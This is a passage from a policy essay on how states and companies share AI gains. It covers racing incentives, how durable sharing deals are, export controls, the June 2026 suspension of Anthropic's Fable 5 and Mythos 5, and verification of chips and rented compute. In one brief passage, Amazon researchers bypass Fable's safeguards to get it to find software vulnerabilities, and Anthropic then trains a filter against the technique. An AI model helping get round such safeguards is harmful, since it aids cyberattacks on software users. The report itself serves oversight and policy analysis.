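The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both of the payoffs each state compares, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. A state prefers to go first once V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). With I = 10, π = 0.5 and no sharing, that threshold is 20. If D is 100, somebody who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 220.

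Sharing the prize raises the point at which going first becomes attractive. Tan calculates the share that would bring it up to the level that is best for both states together:

S = (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the same numbers, the second state would have to receive about 45% of the prize, much more than the 10% to 30% in the earlier illustration, where the follower only had to be no worse off than in a race. The required share approaches half as the possible disaster grows.

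Tan's result assumes that a state that waits faces the same danger as one that goes first. That is plausible if the rival is ready to deploy tomorrow. If waiting gave the rival time for another year of tests, the two losses would no longer cancel. In the earlier illustration, the follower removes the extra danger by standing down, which is why greater danger makes a deal easier.

Other recent models leave more room for restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share a risk of disaster. Gan (2026) explains in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the firms in that model can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries could pause out of self-interest if the costs of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, exceed the benefits of winning. Fear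 of disaster is therefore more likely to encourage restraint years before deployment than in the last weeks of a close race.

Money also does little to discourage a state that races because it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose the state thinks its rival's AI is ten percentage points more likely than its own to cause a disaster in which the state would lose 100. By Tan's reasoning, going first is worth an extra 10 to that state. The leader would do better to show the state its own safety work than to offer it a larger share.

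### When the prize is military power

A state that leads in AI can share money with a rival in any proportion, but it can't give away half of its military superiority and remain superior. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs if they believe their survival is at stake.

In the illustration, suppose defeat would also leave the follower at the leader's mercy, a loss it values at 100. Racing gives it a 20% chance of avoiding that loss, so it now needs 30 rather than 10 to stand down. If only 25 of the prize can be paid in money and the rest is military power, the two cannot reach a deal even if they trust each other completely.

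The leader might do better to make the follower less afraid than to compensate it. Justen suggests sharing defences against missiles and biological weapons, or making verifiable commitments not to build certain offensive systems. Sharing defences also carries risks, since a state with better missile defences may feel freer to attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives more reason to hope for cooperation than its view of payments might suggest. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. Such states need evidence of each other's restraint more than a share of the gains.

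### More racers, and companies as racers

A payment that persuades one follower to stop racing is worth much less to the leader if another continues. Each follower also has a reason to hold out, because the last one still racing can demand the most. And if the leader pays everyone who could compete, other countries may start AI programmes to get paid.

Many of the racers are private companies, which complicates a deal between governments. The United States could promise China part of its tax revenue, but American companies would still be racing each other. Gan models a race between three AI companies, each deciding how much computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Every company has some value of its own, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize but adds to a danger they all share.

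Gan starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which three companies pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The prize is initially half of the companies' combined value.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two companies race | 53% |
| Three companies race | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 81% |
| Three companies, with the prize's share of total value halved | 49% |
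| Three companies, with no reward for arriving early | 12% |
| Three companies under a common limit on research | 6% |

Suppose three companies are each worth 100 regardless of who wins the race, and the winner gets another 300. If they agreed to divide half of the prize equally, each would be sure of 150 and the winner would get another 150. Their total value would be unchanged, but winning would matter less. Even without any reward for speed, the companies would go faster than under a common limit, because each considers only its own losses from a catastrophe.

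These percentages illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the difference between racing and a common limit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

In this model, if every company published all its discoveries at once, none could gain an advantage by racing, and they would slow down as much as under the common limit. Partial sharing may narrow the gap between companies and intensify the race. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so part of the advantage of winning would remain. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

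No company can achieve much of this alone. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common limit, the others would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. An agreement among all of them might conflict with competition law, under which profit sharing between rivals is generally suspect. In September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and Gan notes that even their planned meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

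### When the leader will later be far stronger

A state that wins a race to very powerful AI may become so rich and well defended that nobody can punish it for breaking a promise to share the gains. Justen points out that other states may refuse a deal because they expect this, even if the leader is sincere. They would then doubt the promise most when the gains are largest, which is also when they have the most reason to race.

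Paying part of the share in advance reduces the trust required. In the original illustration, no deal is possible if the follower sees only a 20% chance that the leader will keep its promise. But if the leader pays 5 now and promises another 25 after it wins, the follower values the offer at 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10, which is just enough for it to accept. However, the leader must make the first payment from money it already has, and a follower that intends to cheat could keep the payment and continue racing.

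Justen proposes small, reversible steps to limit what either side can lose. For example, China might halt its most advanced work but keep its laboratories, so that it could restart if the United States stopped paying. Both sides could also put valuable assets in escrow with a neutral party, which would hand them over if the owner broke the agreement. These measures work best while the two sides are still fairly equal. A halted laboratory falls further behind every month, and assets that seem valuable today may matter little to a state that has won the race.

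Sharing power would give the follower something more durable. If it held a copy of the leader's model weights, it could keep using them even if the leader broke its promises. But the weights would also help the follower race, so the leader would have to accept a stronger rival to make its promise believable.

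## How long sharing arrangements last

Few recipients get a copy of the best models' weights. Most rely on API access, rented computing time or future shipments of chips, all of which the provider can stop. These recipients need a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

Providers stop sharing for several reasons. Their interests may change, as when Meta moved from publishing its strongest models to selling access to them. A new government may not want what its predecessor was paying for. Supplies may run short, so that the provider needs what it promised to others. A provider may also withdraw access to put pressure on a recipient that has come to depend on it. Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to be sceptical, because promises between countries often lack the strong enforcement that courts can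 provide within a country.

### When it pays to continue

Whether a provider keeps sharing depends on how much it values the future. Suppose sharing is worth 10 a year to the provider, it has already had this year's benefit, and withdrawing now would bring it a one-time gain of 40. If it values each year at 80% of the year before, then continuing to share forever is worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, which adds up to 40. At 80% the provider is indifferent between sharing and withdrawing, and below 80% it withdraws.

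The benefit may also disappear, for example because the recipient finds another supplier. In general, the provider continues if:

v × (1 − p) ≥ W ÷ (W + b)

Here v is the value the state puts on next year compared with this year, p is the yearly chance that the benefit disappears, W is the one-off gain from withdrawing, and b is the yearly benefit of continuing. With v at 95% and p at 5%, the left side is 0.90 and the deal holds. If p rises to 20%, the left side falls to 0.76 and the deal fails.

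Elections can easily add that much risk. If the opposition has an even chance of winning every four years and would cancel the deal, the risk of cancellation averages about 16% a year, which alone brings the left side to just under 0.80. A shortage affects the other side of the condition by raising the gain from withdrawing. Even the safer provider, at 0.90, will break its promise once withdrawing is worth more than about 93.

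The condition suggests which motives produce lasting deals. A company selling subscriptions earns money every month and gains almost nothing by cutting off a paying customer, so its sales should continue until a government stops them. A government that promotes exports may wait a decade for the influence it wants, so its support should be vulnerable to elections. Barter should last while each side still needs what the other supplies, and aid given in exchange for votes should last while the votes matter. A donor who gives according to need gets little in return, so its aid should be cut early in a shortage. Safety bargains should last longest, because the danger remains and the provider benefits from each year of compliance. Deals to discourage racing should be less durable, because the leader gains most from breaking its promise just as it wins.

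### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries that faced caps. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the cap was roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. Companies such as G42 could get much higher limits if they accepted security checks and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

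The rule also let a government double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one purpose was to make other countries dependent on American AI before China could build enough chips to offer an alternative, a plan that needs years of steady policy.

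The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries it had placed in a second tier. Like its predecessor, the new administration wanted the world to use American AI and wanted to keep it from rivals, but it dropped the offer anyway, so even a motive that both parties support doesn't protect a particular deal.

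The repeal became formal only in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirmed that officials had never enforced the rule. For 18 months, exporters had relied on a statement that the government would not enforce it. A foreign government that had started changing its laws to earn the higher cap would have received nothing in return, but it also escaped the cap, so this broken promise was milder than most.

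### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreigners everywhere, although the company wanted to keep selling. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

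Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse and computing time for tests. Foreign customers had no part in the talks that decided when they would get the model back.

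They could hardly have predicted the order from published law either. Mayer Brown note that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. The department also based the order on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to every foreigner in the world. Commerce can impose such requirements by private letter, as it has often done for chip exports to China, and Just Security observed that it did not publish this one. One customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

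The direct damage was probably small. Anthropic had released both models on June 9, so customers had only three days to build on them, and they could fall back on the older Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that businesses were especially exposed if their software automatically adopted the newest model. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access to Fable.

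The American cut-off did more damage to confidence. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, says in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of such a cut-off seriously until it happened. In terms of the condition, foreign customers now see withdrawal as more likely and will look harder for other suppliers, which makes the American benefit from sharing less certain.

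Rivals used the opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But Z.ai must have trained its model before the order, and nearly all of the growth on OpenRouter must also have come before it, since the article appeared only 19 days afterward. The order gave Chinese companies a good argument for selling models that many people already used.

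American technology controls may keep swinging between strict and loose. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, compare them with the steadier controls of the Cold War. In 1960, the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, so companies had good reason not to anger it. By 2024 its share was 19%, and many technology companies depended on foreign sales and lobbied against limits on them. Bloomfield and Gordon would use tax credits to compensate companies for lost sales and so reduce their resistance. This might make the rules more predictable for customers abroad, but it would also give the companies that want to sell to them, their best allies in Washington, less reason to lobby for access.

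### COVAX and the problem of shortage

The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test of sharing by need. In 2020, the World Health Organization and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

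Rich governments also made their own contracts with manufacturers and took most of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India, and expected up to 90 million doses from it in March and April 2021. When infections surged in India, the government kept the vaccines for its own people. In September COVAX cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion doses, and it did not get regular deliveries from the institute again until late November. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had met less than half of its original target on time.

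COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. That was close to its original target, but two years late, and by then most people had already caught the virus and a dose was far less useful. Late donations also caused waste. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mainly because they would soon expire.

India still cared about its reputation as a supplier, but keeping the doses had become much more valuable because they could save Indian lives that month. Few governments would have exported them. The same could happen with AI if a large cyberattack led a government to reserve computing power for its own hospitals and banks. Countries that rented that computing power would lose it just when they needed it to defend themselves. Unlike used vaccine doses, the computing power would still be there after the emergency,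 so the government could restore their access.

These cases are a biased sample, because each is well known for having gone wrong. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme and the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund have each run for decades, which gives some support to the prediction that safety bargains last. Providers in both programmes benefit each year that the recipients comply.

### How control of a hub becomes a weapon

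*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government can use an ordinary commercial network to apply pressure. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whichever hub already reaches the most others. The companies that run the hubs usually want only efficiency and revenue. But a government that has legal authority over a hub, and the agencies and laws it needs to give the hub orders, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

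One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace the money of suspected terrorists. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to sell oil.

Hosted AI models fit this account fairly well. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that when a foreigner uses an American model through an API, the weights stay in the United States and only access crosses the border. The government can therefore block access by sending one letter to one company. A government with authority over the company could also try to monitor use by obtaining the Fable customer data that Anthropic keeps for 30 days to detect misuse.

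But AI hubs have a weaker hold on their users than SWIFT does. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, while a hospital can use a model that no other hospital uses. A leading AI company's power comes mostly from the quality of its models, and that advantage fades. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after somebody has demonstrated it, so that more actors find it worth acquiring. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so the threat to withdraw a particular model loses much of its force in about that time. The threat to withdraw computing power should remain effective for longer, because a new chip industry takes many years to build.

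The June order showed that the United States controls a chokepoint, but it did not use it to pressure other countries, because it asked foreign users for nothing in return. The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, is a clearer example of pressure. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he has no access to American digital services because the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

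### When an offer is really a threat

An inducement makes the recipient better off if it accepts and no worse off if it refuses, while coercion threatens to make it worse off for refusing. As with the chip licences for China, whether an offer is an inducement or coercion depends on the starting point used for comparison. A provider can change that starting point by imposing a new control and then offering to ease it in exchange for concessions.

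It is hard to judge how generous the Diffusion Rule's offer to other countries was. Suppose a country had planned to import 80,000 advanced chips by 2027, which it could have bought without a licence before the rule. The rule would have capped its imports at 50,000. Signing an arrangement with Washington would have raised the cap to 100,000, enough for the planned purchase. That was a generous offer compared with the lower cap, but the country would have been changing its policies to regain access it had the year before.

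American officials could reply that the cap was meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. If the United States would have imposed it even with no hope of concessions, then lifting it for countries that reduce that risk is a fair exchange. A useful test is whether each condition addresses the reason for the restriction. Stricter export controls in the recipient country clearly do, but alignment on clean energy has much less to do with smuggled chips, so that condition looks more like pressure.

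An inducement can also become coercion over time. Suppose a tax authority accepts free access to a foreign model and, over ten years, closes its own computer department. If the provider then ends the gift with two years' notice, it has behaved reasonably. But if it threatens to cut off access next week unless the country changes its vote at the United Nations, the country would be worse off refusing than if it had never accepted the gift.

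### How recipients protect themselves

The cheapest protection against a cut-off is a second supplier. Suppose a tax authority would lose $20 million if it went without its AI system for a month, and keeping a replacement tested and ready costs $1 million a year. The replacement is worth having if the chance of such a cut-off is above 5% a year. But a customer can lose access to two suppliers at once if both are in the same country. While the controls on Fable were still in force, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

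A supplier from a third country gives better protection against coercion, but its product is usually weaker. According to GPPi, European governments can either build up companies that are neither American nor Chinese, which takes more investment and means accepting less capable AI for now, or use the market leaders and remain open to coercion. Businesses are divided. In a survey that Birchall cites, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep their AI work at home, but 43% of respondents said cost and performance still mattered more than sovereignty.

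Local data centres are the most expensive defence, and they protect less than many politicians suggest. The French council warns that hosting data and computing power in France would not stop Washington from switching off an American service there, though it might help France in negotiations. The European Commission's plan of June 2026 aims for €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend one and a half times that amount on infrastructure in 2026 alone. Nolan reports that the Commission has not yet settled who will pay, and that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty.

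A local data centre protects much better when it runs an open-weight model, because no foreign company then has to approve each use. Singapore's national model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as does K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. The user has to pay for chips and engineers and accept a model somewhat behind the best. It also still depends on a foreign company for the next version, but this dependence is less immediate because the old version keeps working. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested to Nolan that Europe should concentrate on small models that need less electricity and computing power. Such models are probably the only way a country like Malawi can afford to own any part of its AI.

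Some states have bought shares in the provider. State-owned funds from Qatar and Singapore, for example, invested in Anthropic in 2025. A stake earns money if the company does well, and managers may listen to large shareholders. But owning shares doesn't protect a state from export controls, because the company has to obey the law whoever owns it. Users in Qatar and Singapore lost access to Fable on June 12 along with everyone else.

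Countries can also share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Each would pay less than it would alone but would depend on the others to keep sharing in an emergency, and COVAX is a discouraging precedent. These defences are all weaker than making something the provider needs, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

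### How to make a promise firmer

A provider can deliver in advance. A government that has already received 30,000 chips doesn't need to trust a promise to send them, and it won't lose them because of an election abroad. But the provider gives up its leverage by delivering early, so early delivery works better when the provider wants money than when it wants years of good behaviour.

Sharing through ownership doesn't require a new decision each year. Dennis and colleagues discuss an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. Recipients would earn more if AI made those companies richer, without having to ask a donor for a larger gift. But governments can freeze foreign-owned assets held in their countries. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves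 in 2022, and they could do the same to an unfriendly country's AI shares.

Contracts with penalties make withdrawal less profitable. In the earlier example, the deal with a 20% yearly risk failed because withdrawing gained 40. A penalty of 10 would cut that gain to 30 and lower the required value from 0.80 to 0.75, just low enough for the deal to hold. Penalties work best against companies. In June 2021, a Belgian court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million vaccine doses to the EU by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. COVAX had no comparable way to make the Indian government release its doses.

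The same weakness affects AI contracts, which usually excuse a company that stops service because its government ordered it to. A penalty would have to bind the government itself, perhaps through money it deposits abroad. A clear law would also help. Anthropic argued that the power to block unsafe models should be based on a transparent process set out in statute. Foreign customers could not vote on such a law, but they could read it before signing a contract.

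Multilateral bodies protect recipients by spreading the risk that a donor will withdraw. If ten countries each provide a tenth of a shared pool and a new government in one of them stops contributing, recipients lose 10% of their supply. COVAX had many donors but lacked this protection because so much of its early supply came from one manufacturer in one country.

A body that holds its own stock is more reliable. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country that follows the agency's safeguards can buy from this fuel bank if its normal supply breaks down for exceptional reasons. The AI equivalent might be a data centre in a neutral country that keeps a good open-weight model ready to run, so that a hospital system could keep working after a cut-off. Unlike stored uranium, the data centre would need new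 chips every few years, and those would come from the same few suppliers.

The table gives the usual terms for each motive and a rough estimate of how long the sharing lasts. The estimates for safety bargains and shared gains are the least certain, because no AI deal of either kind has ended yet.

| Provider's motive | Typical terms | Expected duration | What is likely to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
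| Profit | Standard contract, payment in advance, few political conditions | A month to a few years at a time, with easy renewal | An export control or a better product |
| Market share and influence | Cheap loans, help with licences, bundled products | About one government's term for the support, often longer for the systems it sells | An election, or the loss of the rival that justified the support |
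| Investment, energy or minerals | Matching steps and frequent renegotiation | Months to a few years | Either side finding another source |
| Political support | Grants and favours with unwritten expectations | As long as the support is useful, such as two years for a Security Council seat | The end of the recipient's usefulness |
| Need or fairness | Grants, free tools and training | One budget to the next, or longer with an endowment | Budget cuts or a shortage at home |
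| Safety commitments | Access for as long as the recipient follows the rules | Possibly decades | Good AI becoming available without the rules |
| Less racing | A share of future gains, with some paid early | Until one side is close to winning | The leader no longer fearing its rivals |

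## Checking that each side keeps its promises

Penalties, deposits and the threat of withdrawal work only if somebody notices when one side breaks its word. Somebody has to check both that the recipient uses what it got as agreed and that the provider delivers what it promised. Suppose a state gets 10,000 chips on condition that it doesn't pass them on, and expects another 10,000 next year. The provider's government may send an inspector to check whether any chips are missing. If the second shipment never comes, the recipient can complain, but it usually can't send an inspector of its own.

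Most writing on verification deals only with whether the recipient keeps its promises. For example, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to make computing more visible, including a registry of chips and reports from cloud companies. All four are checks on those who hold or use compute. This focus is understandable, since a chip that reaches a hostile army may do more harm than a late delivery. But a recipient that can't check the provider has less reason to accept checks on itself.

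### Chips and rented computing

Chips are the easiest to check. As Sastry and colleagues point out, computing hardware is physical and easy to measure, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. An inspector can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with the seller's shipping list. American officials and Nvidia already make such visits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky.

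A location report can replace some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. The method works only if each chip holds a secret key that no other machine can copy. Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced earlier that year, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips.

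In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes going further by giving every leading chip a unique identity in a registry that records each change of owner. Auditors would then check chips at random.

The owner of a data centre that rents out computing knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. Those records are normally enough to spot a large training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks. But the customer's name may reveal little if its real owner is a company in another country.

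The kind of work the chips are doing is harder to establish. Training a model and answering users' questions produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, so an operator can often guess which is happening, but a customer who wants to hide the work can obscure the patterns. Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work. Nobody is known to run such a system between states.

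### Models and money

The owner of a model behind an API can record every request, so it has better evidence of how customers behave than any chip seller. AI companies use these records to find and close abusive accounts. Some also check who owns their customers. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it offers no service, such as China. The drawback of recording requests is that the provider sees what its customers are working on.

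A recipient can check an API too, by asking the same test questions every week and watching for a drop in quality. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024 against the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave measurably different answers. The researchers could prove this only because the weights were public. A ministry that rents a closed model can tell that it has changed since last month but can't compare it with the model the company promised.

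With open-weight models, the recipient's promises are harder to check than the provider's, which is the reverse of the usual problem. The recipient can download the model and test it in an afternoon, so the provider can't cheat on delivery. Once the provider has released the weights, though, it can learn almost nothing about how people use them. A licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce against someone the provider can't identify. Researchers are working on hidden marks that would let a provider recognise its own model in somebody else's product, but these wouldn't reveal a model running on a private server.

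Auditors have long experience of tracing money through financial records. In 1996, researchers in Uganda compared what the government had sent to primary schools in the first half of the 1990s with what the schools had received, and found that on average only 13% of the grants had arrived. A donor that had looked only at the treasury's books would have missed this. Fungibility is harder to detect, because a genuine receipt for a medical AI system doesn't show how the ministry used the money it saved.

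| What passes | Checks on the recipient in use in 2026 | Still research or a proposal | How the recipient can check the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Counts, serial numbers, site visits, optional location software | A worldwide registry, compulsory location reports | Count and test what arrives |
| Rented compute | Customer's identity, number of chips, hours used | Proof of the type of work that keeps its content private | Measure speed and hours of service |
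| API access | Usage records, ownership checks | Checks that hide requests from the provider | Repeat the same test questions |
| Open-weight models | Almost none | Hidden marks that identify a copy | Download the model and test it |
| Money | Audits, receipts, surveys of final recipients | Few new methods needed | Compare receipts with published pledges |

### How many chips an inspector has to see

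An inspector doesn't have to look at every chip. Suppose a data centre bought 10,000 and has secretly passed on 200, or 2%. If the inspector picks one serial number at random, there is a 98% chance that the chip is where it should be. The chance that 150 randomly chosen chips are all present is roughly:

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05

So the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. On average, three of the 150 will be missing.

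For the same 95% chance of finding a missing chip, the number to inspect is roughly 3 divided by the share missing, so the size of the data centre hardly matters. If 2,000 chips were missing from 100,000, a sample of 150 would do just as well. Small thefts are much harder to catch. With 100 chips missing from 10,000, the same sample has a 78% chance of finding one, and with 20 missing it has only a 26% chance. A clean result is therefore good evidence against large-scale diversion but can't show that every chip is there.

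The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete and accurate list of the chips, and that the operator can't predict which ones the inspector will choose. It also assumes that the operator can't pass off a substitute as a missing chip or bring in chips from another site for the inspection. If the data centre has sent some broken chips back for repair, the inspector needs a way to confirm that, or honest operators will fail the inspection.

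The inspector must also choose chips one by one. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so an inspector who opens 19 servers can count 152 chips. But if the operator passed on 25 whole servers, the inspector has effectively made 19 choices rather than 150, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 32%.

Even a perfect count of the chips can't show who is using them. In 2025, when journalists reported suspicions about the Singapore company Megaspeed, Nvidia said it had visited the company's sites and found its chips where they should be. But an engineer in Shanghai can train a model remotely on chips that never leave Malaysia.

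### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them legally in a nearby country, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

Many in Congress considered this a loophole. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). By late August 2026, the administration was considering limits of its own, which could mean more compliance work for data centres in Southeast Asia (Wang, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, 2026).

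Then a scandal broke over Megaspeed, which supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid scrutiny of his ties to her, and BIS announced the new rule days later.

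Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But officials had been considering such limits since at least August, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

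The first part of the rule concerns data centre customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese because of its parent. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to these customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

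"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200 chips reach that total. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform roughly 2.3 × 10^24 calculations in three months. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 calculations, so a customer just below the threshold would need about two years to perform that many. The threshold allows ordinary business use and smaller models, but it rules out unlicensed training of frontier models.

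The rule also addresses some ways around the threshold. Morrison Foerster explain that it counts linked data centres together if they share work as one system. It also covers later changes in use, so a data centre that imports chips for local hospitals and then rents them to a large Chinese developer needs a licence at that point, even if it took no part in the original export.

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories all have to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control them. A data centre has to identify the end user behind each account. American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so suppliers mostly can't escape a duty based on what they "know" by staying ignorant. But officials have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

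The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption doesn't cover the first part, so the American company would still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers there.

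The rule took effect on November 19, before the public could comment, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers must get a licence by about February 17, which may be impossible for many of them. In the CSIS survey of March 2026, more than half of companies reported that licence reviews took over 180 days on average.

The rule also applies to governments. Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or bans on particular companies. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a design from a restricted customer is harmless. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals contestable. After little more than two weeks, there is no enforcement record to judge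 the rule by.

### Who has a reason to look hard

A rule like this relies on sellers to investigate people who are paying them. Suppose a company suspects that a customer will divert its chips. If it investigates, it will lose the sale. If it doesn't, it keeps the profit but risks a fine. It does better to investigate only if:

chance of discovery × fine > profit on the sale

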